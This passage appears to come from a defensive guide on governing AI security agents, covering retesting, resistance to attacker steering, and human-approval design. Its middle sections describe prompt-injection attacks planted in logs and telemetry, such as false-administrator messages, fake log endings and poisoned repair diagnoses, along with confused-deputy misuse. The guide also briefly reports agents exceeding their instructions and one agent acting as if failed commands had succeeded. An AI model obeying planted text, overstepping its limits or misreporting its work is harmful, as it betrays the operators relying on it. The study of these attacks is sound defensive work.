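A test result applies to the system and network as they were when the company tested them. A new model version is the clearest reason to repeat the tests. When Tsegai and colleagues ran their improved design with five other models, its score ranged from 0.098 to 0.952, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. The largest model didn't score highest. Newer versions aren't always better either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% for planning, while the older K2.5 scored 50.7%. The vendor contract should therefore require notice of any model change and let the company keep the old version while it tests the new one.

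A changed prompt also calls for a retest, even if the change looks small. For example, an instruction to be careful with finance laptops, added after the agent wrongly isolated one, could make it less likely to isolate a finance laptop that really is infected. A changed network calls for a retest too, because traffic that used to be suspicious may become normal if the company switches payment provider or merges with another business. New tools, permissions and detection rules also call for one because they change what the agent can do or see.

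Repeating every stage in full after every change would take years. A quicker method is to run the old and new versions side by side in shadow mode and have analysts examine the cases where they disagree. The new version can't add mistakes in the cases where the two agree. Two versions can make the same number of mistakes on different cases, so comparing total scores isn't enough. In one comparison of 300 alerts, GPT-4.1 and a much smaller model had identical totals but disagreed on two alerts.

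Some changes go unreported, such as a developer connecting a test server to the public website. The company should therefore also repeat the replay and simulation tests on a schedule, perhaps every three months. If the agent makes a serious mistake in live use, the company should return it to shadow mode for that kind of action and add the incident to the tests that every later version must pass.

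## Preventing attackers from steering the system

The tests in the previous section mostly measure how often the system is wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. In a real intrusion, the attacker supplies some of the evidence and benefits from particular mistakes, so error rates measured on ordinary data don't predict how often the system will make them.

Suppose a company's agent raises 100 alarms about hostile traffic from business partners' addresses during shadow mode, and 95 are real. The company then lets it block those addresses without asking. An attacker who discovers this triggers 400 more alarms of the same kind, all false. The agent works as before, but only 95 of the 500 alarms (19%) are now real. With the invented losses used earlier, acting on an alarm isn't justified if the chance that it's real is below 20%, however fast the attack is.

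An attacker can also make repeated attempts at prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI reads so that the AI follows the attacker's instructions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports tests in which agents running on open models carried out a planted task in 9% to 30% of runs when the planted text followed a certain format. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 9% success rate has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

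An attacker may want the system to ignore an intrusion, to harm its owner by blocking or shutting down something vital, or to use its permissions on the attacker's behalf. Defending against one of these attacks can make another easier.

### Making the system ignore an intrusion

Security logs are full of text that outsiders wrote. A web server may record the page a visitor asked for and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor can put almost anything in either. Outsiders can also write what they like in file names, attempted user names and support tickets. Ordinary software can store this text without acting on it, but a language model receives it together with its instructions and may confuse the two. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". An intruder can exploit it by leaving a message in the logs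 for the AI that will later investigate the intrusion.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added messages meant to mislead the model to invented log entries that recorded attacks, then had GPT-4o-mini assess the entries. Simply ordering the model to ignore previous instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. Falsely claiming to be the security administrator succeeded with 68% of the entries when the model had no added protection.

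Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict of "harmless", misled the model in 96% of cases. The summaries usually omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely labelled it harmless, so software that checks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all these failures. The test used one small, old model that couldn't take any action, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

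### Making the system harm its owner

An attacker can get a company to block its own payment provider by sending hostile traffic that appears to come from the provider. The sender of a network packet fills in the return address and can enter someone else's. Replies go to the real owner of that address, so the forger usually can't complete the exchange of messages that opens a web connection. Counting only completed connections as evidence therefore stops the simplest forgeries. This doesn't help if the attacker has broken into one of the provider's machines or uses a cloud service that shares the provider's address.

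Attackers can provoke other defensive actions. Someone who repeatedly enters wrong passwords for an executive's account may get it disabled. Attackers can exploit fixed rules the same way, and a never-block list protects only the connections that someone thought to include.

Language models give attackers another way to misdirect a block. The security company LevelBlue planted an instruction in a web request to make a log-summarising assistant replace the attacker's address with a different one. A program that blocked the address in the altered summary would cut off an innocent party and leave the attacker connected. The program should take the address from the original record instead.

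*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a subtler method, in which an attacker makes small changes to several logs so that harmless events look connected. A defence that searches for linked events then treats them as an attack. There seem to be no public reports of criminals tricking an AI agent into blocking its owner's services, but attackers have long forged addresses and deliberately triggered account lockouts.

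### False telemetry and harmful repairs

Telemetry is the data that computer systems record about their own operation, including logs, performance measurements and traces of individual requests. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can use telemetry to steer agents that diagnose and repair IT faults. The attacker in the study had no account on the target system and no knowledge of the agent.

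An automated tool explored the target's public pages and sent faulty requests, which the application recorded as errors. The records included text in which the attacker gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a repair that would weaken security. In one example, the attacker blamed an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a source the attacker controlled. The agent accepted this diagnosis and added the server's real version number, which the attacker hadn't supplied. Anyone reviewing the proposed repair would therefore have seen a correct version number supporting the false diagnosis.

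Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of two agent designs, two models, three applications and three harmful repairs five times, for a total of 180 trials. Another AI model compared the agent's proposed repair with the attacker's and judged that they matched in 90% of trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, so current models may resist better.

Ten standard prompt injections all failed on the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and the agent often recognised them as malicious. The false diagnoses were harder to spot because they offered a wrong answer to the question the agent was already working on, rather than telling it to abandon its task. Injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of them, and a third detector missed 85%. A company that tests its agent only with crude commands could therefore overestimate how well it resists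 attack.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work in security operations centres too, but they didn't test it there. The nearest follow-ups are demonstrations at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a summary by the vendor PointGuard AI, reports that text from requests that security tools had correctly blocked stayed in the logs and later steered agents towards unauthorised repairs. These were laboratory tests, but Nakajima reported at Black Hat Asia 2026 that people had already observed injections aimed at AI-based analysis.

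### The confused deputy

An attacker can use the agent's permissions without stealing its password if the agent becomes a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

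In joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, a patch agent makes the mistake of clearing the firewall logs at an insider's request. The agent had permission to delete logs, but the insider didn't belong to the IT group with that authority. The agencies also warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave audit records that look legitimate, which delays detection.

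An outsider can exploit an agent this way by planting text in material that a legitimate user asks it to examine. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute hid instructions in untrusted code that agents were checking for security problems, and got the agents to run an attacker's commands on the machines they were running on. An investigation agent could be a more valuable target, because forensic tools often have extensive rights over the machines they examine.

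### Treating logs as data only

One defence is to tell the model that everything in a log is evidence and never an instruction. Pandey and Bhujang tested this by labelling each field as untrusted. They then added either a filter for suspicious phrases or a restriction limiting the model's output to fixed answers.

| Defence | False administrator, when labelling entries | False log ending, when summarising | Average over all attacks and tasks |
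|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Labelled fields | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Labelled fields and phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Labelled fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Attackers succeeded least often, on average, when the model was limited to fixed answers, but labels alone worked better against the false administrator. Planted text can still change how a model interprets the evidence and lead it to pick the wrong answer from a short list.

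A second model can screen for planted instructions before the agent acts. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that could choose to block an address, delete a file or stop a program. Fixed patterns caught only 3 of 20 planted instructions. A language model that screened the alerts caught 18, but one of the two it missed was an attempt to misuse the agent's tools. Two misses in 20 are consistent with a long-run miss rate of up to 28%. The prototype also checked that each response named a permitted action, but it did not check whether the target was safe to block.

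Removing outsiders' text altogether is a stronger defence. Pasquini and colleagues' tool, AIOpsShield, sends harmless marker text through the application to find where outsiders' input appears in the telemetry. It then replaces the text in those places with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the earlier attacks against AIOpsShield, none worked. When there was no attack, the agent completed 17 of 36 fault-finding runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it.

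AIOpsShield fails if its setup misses a field or the attacker finds another route, such as a malicious tool. The test also didn't include an attacker who had redesigned the attack to get around the defence. For security agents, the text that AIOpsShield removes may be the evidence they need. An agent investigating a break-in through a web form usually needs to know what the visitor typed, although a repair agent rarely does.

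An organisation can reduce this loss by having the model write a program to search the logs instead of reading them all itself. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes such a system. The model still reads a few sample lines to learn the format, and an attacker may have written one of them.

After the DEF CON demonstrations, IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommended separating analysis from execution and giving agents that read logs no power to change anything. This prevents planted text from directly triggering an action, but the agent that reads can still pass a false conclusion to the program that acts. Logging each stage separately helps investigators find where that happened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnosis system with four logged stages, which made it possible to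 find the failed stage and rerun the work from there.

### Requiring two independent sources

A false conclusion is less dangerous if the system must confirm it with a source the attacker can't also control. A second clue makes an alarm more credible only if it is more common in attacks than in harmless activity. If an attacker can plant that clue at will, it doesn't help distinguish real attacks from staged ones.

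Two records from different products may not be independent. For example, a firewall and a traffic sensor on the same connection will both record a forged return address. The monitoring program on the server that was supposedly attacked would provide better confirmation, as would a phone call to the partner whose address appears in the logs.

Confirmation fails if the attacker controls every source. The guarantees for the defence in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense* assume that at least one source of telemetry remains trustworthy. An intruder with administrator rights across the network may be able to alter every source, so at least one should be somewhere those rights don't apply.

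Accurate data can still lead to a false conclusion. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) points out that an attacker can bias what an automated defender observes by acting on the network, without tampering with any data. If somebody enters 500 wrong passwords for the executive's account, the logs will record the attempts correctly, but disabling the account may still be the wrong response.

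Requiring two sources to agree before the system acts also makes it easier for an intruder to hide, because the intruder needs to silence only one of them. The organisation can avoid this by requiring two independent sources both before the system takes a damaging action and before it dismisses a serious alarm. If the sources disagree, a person should decide.

### Checking who is asking

Ordinary code should check both the patch agent's rights and the requester's, and allow an action only if both permit it. It should also treat the patch and the log deletion as separate requests, so that approving the patch doesn't also approve the deletion. The agencies recommend verifying the caller's identity, requiring cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, and holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. IANS advises giving each agent its own identity instead of letting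 it act under a user's, which also makes it easier to tell afterwards who did what.

These checks don't stop an administrator who abuses real authority, or a thief using the administrator's account. They also do little against prompt injection. In the AI Now demonstration, the harmful instructions were in the code the agent was asked to examine, so the person who asked could have been fully entitled to do so. When an alarm starts an automatic response, there may be no requester to check. The system's own code then has to compare each action with the job the agent was given, so that an agent investigating a laptop can't change the office firewall.

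### Raising the evidence required

The system should require stronger evidence for more damaging actions. An alert from the monitoring program might be enough to isolate one laptop. Before disabling an account, the system could also require evidence from a source outsiders can't write to. Before it blocks a partner, a person could call the partner on a number already on file.

Estimates of the damage from a wrong action should assume that an attacker chooses the target and the time. Wrongly isolating an average laptop might cost £500, but isolating the finance director's on the last day of the accounting year might cost £50,000. If correctly isolating a compromised laptop prevents a £50,000 loss, the probability of compromise needed to justify isolation rises from about 1% to 50%.

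This defence takes time, which helps an attacker who really has broken into a partner. The company can limit the risk by temporarily restricting the partner's connection to the one service it needs while somebody checks. The attacker may also switch to triggering many actions with lower requirements, such as isolating laptops, so the limits on how many laptops the system may isolate have to apply even when every alarm looks convincing.

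### Whether prompt injection can be ruled out

Nobody can currently rule out prompt injection for an agent that has to interpret outsiders' text. Pasquini and colleagues call it an open problem in general, especially against attackers who adapt to the defences. The agencies say that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. An organisation can close particular routes by keeping some outside text from reaching the model. But a security agent has to examine what attackers do, so closing every route would leave it with little to investigate.

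An organisation should therefore set authority levels as if an attacker could sometimes make the agent take any action its permissions allow. The harm grades proposed earlier still work under this assumption because they don't depend on how often the system is wrong, but thresholds based on past accuracy fail, as the 400 faked alarms showed.

Some entries in the table of graded actions need extra conditions:

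- Summarising threat reports is low-risk only if analysts still read the original evidence before dismissing a serious alarm.
- Blocking a "known malicious" domain without approval is safe only if outsiders can't add to the list. Gazani and colleagues warn that attackers can submit false entries to public threat feeds, including text meant for the AI.
- Failed log-ons alone should never disable the executive's account. The earlier grade allowed the system to go ahead at night if nobody objected, and an attacker could choose that moment.

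For any other action, the company can ask whether it could tolerate an intruder triggering it once. It could probably tolerate an intruder isolating one ordinary laptop, but not rewriting the office firewall or installing software from a new source. The last two need a person's approval, and the approver needs to see the original evidence, because planted text that has misled the agent will also affect its explanation.

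## Designing human approval and assigning responsibility

Requiring human approval protects an organisation only if the approver has time to examine each request and refuses the bad ones. Studies of people supervising AI agents give reason to doubt that either condition is met.

### Approving each action or watching for mistakes

Organisations usually supervise an agent in one of two ways. With a "human in the loop", the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a "human on the loop", the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

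If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes four minutes to review, the reviews take 20 hours a day. Having one reviewer on duty at all times is just enough to cover this, but if requests arrive at random times, the average request waits about ten minutes before its review starts. The wait and the review together take about 14 minutes, out of the 29 minutes that CrowdStrike gives as the average breakout time. A second reviewer on every shift would cut the average wait to under a minute.

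An attack makes the queue much worse because the requests arrive at about the same time. If 30 come in within a few minutes, one reviewer needs two hours to clear them, and four reviewers still need about half an hour.

If a person monitors the agent instead of approving each action, actions don't wait in a queue, but the person can prevent a mistake only if the agent pauses before acting. If the agent isolates a laptop within two seconds, the person can only release it afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. People may also intervene less than their employer expects. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give it more freedom as they gain experience but don't intervene much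 more often. They may have learned that the agent needs little correction, or they may be missing its mistakes.

Approval therefore suits actions that can wait 15 minutes, and monitoring suits actions that staff can quickly undo. Neither works for an action that is both urgent and hard to undo. In those cases, it is better to use a smaller action prepared in advance, such as the short pause in one zone's traffic suggested earlier.

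### Whether analysts accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Automation bias also seems to depend on who is doing the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice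 on easy cases, the odds of following it were about 60% lower in the West Point sample.

The most direct evidence from security work is also fairly encouraging. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. The assistant and the analysts reached the same verdict on 72 tickets and opposite verdicts on seven. In all seven, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. In one of them, the assistant reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference notes mentioned that malware, and the analyst rejected the claim. These results don't show whether analysts would catch the assistant dismissing a real attack, or how carefully they checked the tickets on which they agreed with it.

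People's first experiences with a system may affect how carefully they check it later. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated alerts with an AI tool. Those who received good advice early often came to accept almost all of the tool's advice, while those who saw errors early still distrusted it after it improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded advice more readily. Not all of them were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some saw errors earlier than others. If the pattern is real, reviewers may stop checking a system that performs well in its first month.

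For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. In almost every interview, over-reliance on AI received the highest rating of the five risks discussed. One manager described how staff skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making decisions and nobody has noticed the change. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

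Most of those interviewed wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people, but more false alarms could make that check worse. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared a group judging alerts that were 50% false with a group judging alerts that were 86% false. The second group's median precision was 47% lower, and its members took 40% longer. An organisation can't make a poor detector safe by sending all its doubtful alarms to a reviewer.

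### Approval fatigue

The largest datasets on approving agents' requests come from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They probably read plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

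To test whether reviewers pay attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

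Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so an analyst protecting an employer's network would presumably be more careful. In an earlier test, the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include many firewall changes.

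Poor requests contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects. (Some reports involved both.)

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. This is a reason not to widen an agent's authority just because staff approved its last 500 requests.

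### The dispute over approving every action

Some vendors and practitioners argue that approval at every step gives attackers the time they need. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026), chief executive of the autonomous defence vendor Sevii, wants AI to find and repair intrusions "without waiting for human approval at every step". Dov Yoran made a similar argument to CRN, and he runs Command Zero, which sells an AI investigation platform. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a practitioner's commentary, cites Anthropic's 93% figure to argue that human approval isn't working as its designers intended.

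The queue of 300 requests supports the claim that having a person approve everything is slow, and the fatigue experiments support the claim that a tired approver catches few mistakes. But weak human review doesn't make an agent's decisions any better, so this evidence supports only part of the argument.

The government agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. Their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. These checks protect against the most damaging mistakes but delay the response to a real attack.

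Aubley's position is less absolute than his slogan. The products he describes repair lower-risk machines automatically but let security staff approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems. In practice, the disagreement is over which systems count as high-value, and which of the many actions between isolating a laptop and stopping a factory need approval.

A middle position is that people should set policy in advance and approve only severe actions. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles along these lines:

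- Policy fixes in advance which actions the system may take, what it may never touch, how long its actions may last and what it does if it fails.
- The system hands control to a person when it passes set limits on time, uncertainty, risk or effects on outsiders.
- Third parties can audit its decisions.
- Operators coordinate with others whose systems an automatic action might affect, including across borders.

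These principles are proposals, and an organisation could easily set the limits too low. If each of the four limits independently stops 10% of actions, together they stop about 34%. For an agent that takes 300 actions a day, people would then have to review about 100 of them, which would take about seven hours.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a form of the middle position on 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

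The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked to approve each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 had run automatically. The rules did reduce the average number of requests from 18 to about 11.

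The result shows that a policy saves little work if most of its rules require human approval. It doesn't show that the middle position fails, because security staff can write more specific rules than Yan's participants could. If a policy settles 240 of the 300 daily requests without review, the daily review time falls from 20 hours to four. With one reviewer, the average wait falls from ten minutes to less than half a minute.

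Staff may need persuading to accept tasks shared between people and automation. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who preferred tasks to be either fully human or fully automated. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually.

Approving a whole plan instead of each step also reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares this with other methods, including "always allow" buttons, which reduce fatigue but expand the agent's permissions in ways users may not notice. For example, a reviewer might approve one plan to isolate two laptops and disable one account. Ordinary code should then restrict the agent to those three targets and require new approval if any of them changes.

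### Putting the evidence and side effects on one screen

A reviewer needs to see what the action will do as well as what the agent wants to run. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests. In one example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but it asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

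| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so reviewers at work, who rarely see an unsafe one, might do worse.

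For the proposed firewall block described earlier, which would have stopped a shop's card payments, the request could look like this:

- **Action:** block all 256 addresses in 203.0.113.0/24 for four hours.
- **Evidence:** one office computer has been contacting an address in this range every 60 seconds, and two nearby addresses also look suspicious. The original records are attached.
- **Side effects:** this would stop all card payments, about 1,500 a day.
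- **Reversal:** the rule expires at 6 a.m., or the duty technician can remove it within a minute.
- **If nobody answers within five minutes:** block only the three suspicious addresses and phone the shift leader.

A reviewer who reads the third line will probably refuse. Ordinary code should write that line from the firewall's rules and traffic records, because an agent that overlooked the payment provider would also leave it out of its explanation. The reviewer should see the evidence before the agent's argument, which should be in neutral language. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer entirely, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can recover from the action, as the fourth line does.

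### Deciding what happens if nobody answers

Every approval request needs a stated default in case no one responds, and the right default depends on the action's authority level. For a severe action, the default should be to do nothing and call a second person. For a moderate one, it can be a smaller version of the action, as in the example. Stopping and escalating, as the agencies advise, is safest when a delay would do little harm.

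The case for acting can also weaken while a request awaits approval. With the £2m and £500,000 losses used earlier, acting without review is better than doing nothing if the chance of a real attack is above 20%. If half of the avoidable loss has already happened by the time the request expires, that threshold rises to 33%. The software should therefore recalculate whether acting is still worthwhile before it applies a default.

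### Making it safe to refuse

A reviewer who expects to get into trouble for refusing a request isn't free to decide. The organisation should judge both approvals and refusals by the evidence the reviewer was shown at the time, even if a refused request turns out to have concerned a real attack. It also shouldn't reward reviewers for speed, since the fastest way to clear a queue is to approve everything.

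A refusal has to remain in force when the agent rewords the request, because otherwise the agent could keep resubmitting it until a more tired reviewer might approve it. Claude Code's automatic review stops and brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. A security team could set a similar limit and require new evidence before the agent resubmits a refused request.

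Reviewers also need enough knowledge to disagree with the model. Some practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that only experts reliably notice a model's errors. An organisation that gives approvals to its newest analysts because the task looks like junior work may get little benefit from the review.

### Inserting wrong proposals

The organisation can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by inserting deliberately wrong proposals among the real ones. The approval rate doesn't show this. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags. In a security operations centre, a false proposal might name the wrong laptop or block an address that belongs to a supplier. Code must ensure that approving a false proposal has no effect.

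If reviewers catch 16 of 20 wrong proposals, their true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At two wrong proposals a day, reaching 100 takes about seven weeks. The team should also insert some proposals known to be right, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every wrong one.

The share of wrong actions that reviewers catch can change which decisions should go to a person. The earlier calculation assumed a catch rate of 80%, and on that basis alarms with a 5% to 67% chance of being real went to a person. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, asking is worthwhile only when the chance that the alarm is real is between about 19% and 25%. If they catch 5%, the rate after 50 requests, asking is never worthwhile in that example. Acting without asking is then the better choice when that chance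 is above 20%, but only because the review has become nearly useless. It would be better to improve the review, for instance by sending fewer requests or including the side effects in them, and then measure the catch rate again.

Staff should know that the organisation deliberately inserts wrong proposals, but not when. Managers should use the results to improve the approval screen and the workload, since using them to punish individuals would discourage honest reporting. The team should avoid inserting wrong proposals during a real attack, when every minute of review matters. Drills can measure how reviewers perform under pressure instead.

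### Naming the people responsible

One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked who would be responsible for an AI's mistake: the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor. An organisation needs to decide this before the agent goes live. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to settle five roles before deployment. The table gives one way to divide the work.

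| Role | What the person does | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Accepts the risk, sets the agent's authority and answers for the results | Naming a committee or the vendor |
| Access approver | Decides which accounts, tools and machines the agent may use | Letting the project team approve its own requests |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's actions and the reviewers' workload | Giving this job to someone who is busy with alerts |
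| Incident reviewer | Investigates wrong actions and missed attacks | Choosing somebody who reports to the owner |
| Person who can stop it | Suspends the agent at any hour, without asking permission | Having no deputy for nights and holidays |

A small company may have to combine some of these roles, but the owner shouldn't investigate the agent's mistakes alone. The person authorised to stop the agent needs the technical access to do so, and the organisation should check that access before an incident.

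The person who approves an action should answer for that decision, within limits. If the organisation gave a reviewer 30 seconds, a misleading summary and 200 requests in a shift, most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the process. When the agent acts without approval, responsibility has to rest with the people who set its limits, because nobody made the decision at that moment. The agencies recommend defining in written policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

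### Recording each action

Investigators need to reconstruct what happened without relying on the agent's own account. Yazdinejad and colleagues call for a record that links each event to the data the system received, its assessment and its action. Combined with the agencies' advice and the needs of human review, the record should contain:

- the alert that started the work, the evidence the agent retrieved and the tools it used
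- the versions of the model, its instructions and the policy in force
- the exact action and target, the account that carried it out and the rule that permitted it
- the approver's name, what was on the screen, the answer and how long it took
- the result, any side effects, and when and by whom the action was reversed

The record has to include the agent's actual output, because rerunning the agent may not reproduce it. It should also include refused requests and alarms the agent dismissed, or investigators cannot study missed attacks.

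The agent must not have permission to alter the record. Cryptographic protection can reveal later changes, and Yazdinejad and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to verify the logs. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce long, repetitive logs that people struggle to use. One solution is to keep a short, readable entry for each action with a link to the full data.

### What the law leaves with the operator

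The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. Under Recital 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components, so an agent that only detects intruders and blocks their traffic would probably fall outside this category.

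Because of the word "solely", a supplier can't rely on the cybersecurity label if the same agent also controls pumps or manages pressure to keep people safe. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but isn't binding, so an operator with a borderline system needs legal advice. The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure are now due to apply from December 2027. They require oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Act mentions automation bias. An exempt organisation could still use these duties as a checklist.

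Organisations whose AI systems fall outside the high-risk category may still have duties under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which covers many organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Their management bodies must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and can be held liable for failures. The organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The directive's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, so organisations may have to report an outage caused by their own AI agent. Each country puts the directive into effect through its own laws, so the details differ.

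A contract with a supplier can let the operator recover some of its losses, but it doesn't transfer these duties. Suppose an agent causes a £2m outage and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of £100,000. The operator bears the other £1.9m even if the supplier was entirely at fault. Before signing, the operator should make sure the contract gives it the full logs and prompt help during an incident, and states who pays if the supplier's update causes a wrong action.

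Contracts also rarely cover effects on neighbouring operators. If an agent at one electricity company blocks traffic that another company depends on, the second company may mistake the block for an attack and respond with a block of its own. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest that operators agree in advance which automatic actions are acceptable, how they will notify each other and whom to call.

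## Limiting, undoing and stopping what the system does

Even a well-tested agent with careful reviewers will sometimes do harm, so an organisation must be able to limit the damage, repair it and stop the agent. Contracts and agreements with neighbours can settle who pays for a wrong action, but they don't reverse it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices for agents mature.

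### What undoing an action restores

Cancelling an action may restore a setting without undoing the action's other effects. Removing a mistaken firewall rule, for example, doesn't recover the lost sales. Reinstalling an infected server produces a clean machine but destroys the evidence on its disk of how the intruder got in and what they did. Some of that evidence may exist nowhere else, as in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. It is therefore better to copy the disk before reinstalling, and to isolate the server at once, because copying 500 GB at 100 MB a second takes about 83 minutes.

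Deleted data returns only if a separate copy exists, and nobody can recall data that has left the network.

Undoing a change also gets harder as other changes follow it. If staff restore Friday's list of firewall rules on Monday, they wipe out every rule that colleagues added over the weekend. The software should record each change separately so that staff can reverse just one. Vanlightly warns in a 2025 blog post, *Remediation*, that running an agent's actions backwards may not repair the damage, because there may be nothing left to reverse. One of his examples is a Gemini agent that carried on as if its earlier commands had succeeded when they hadn't. This is another reason to take the record of changes from the systems themselves.

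Before giving an agent authority over an action, an organisation can ask four questions:

1. Can staff undo it, and what would stay lost?
2. Who can undo it, and is one of those people always on duty?
3. How long did it take in a rehearsal?
4. Will the means of undoing it still work after the action?

The table applies them to five actions. The times are typical guesses, which a rehearsal should replace.

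| Action | What stays lost | Who can undo it, and how fast | How the action could prevent its own reversal |
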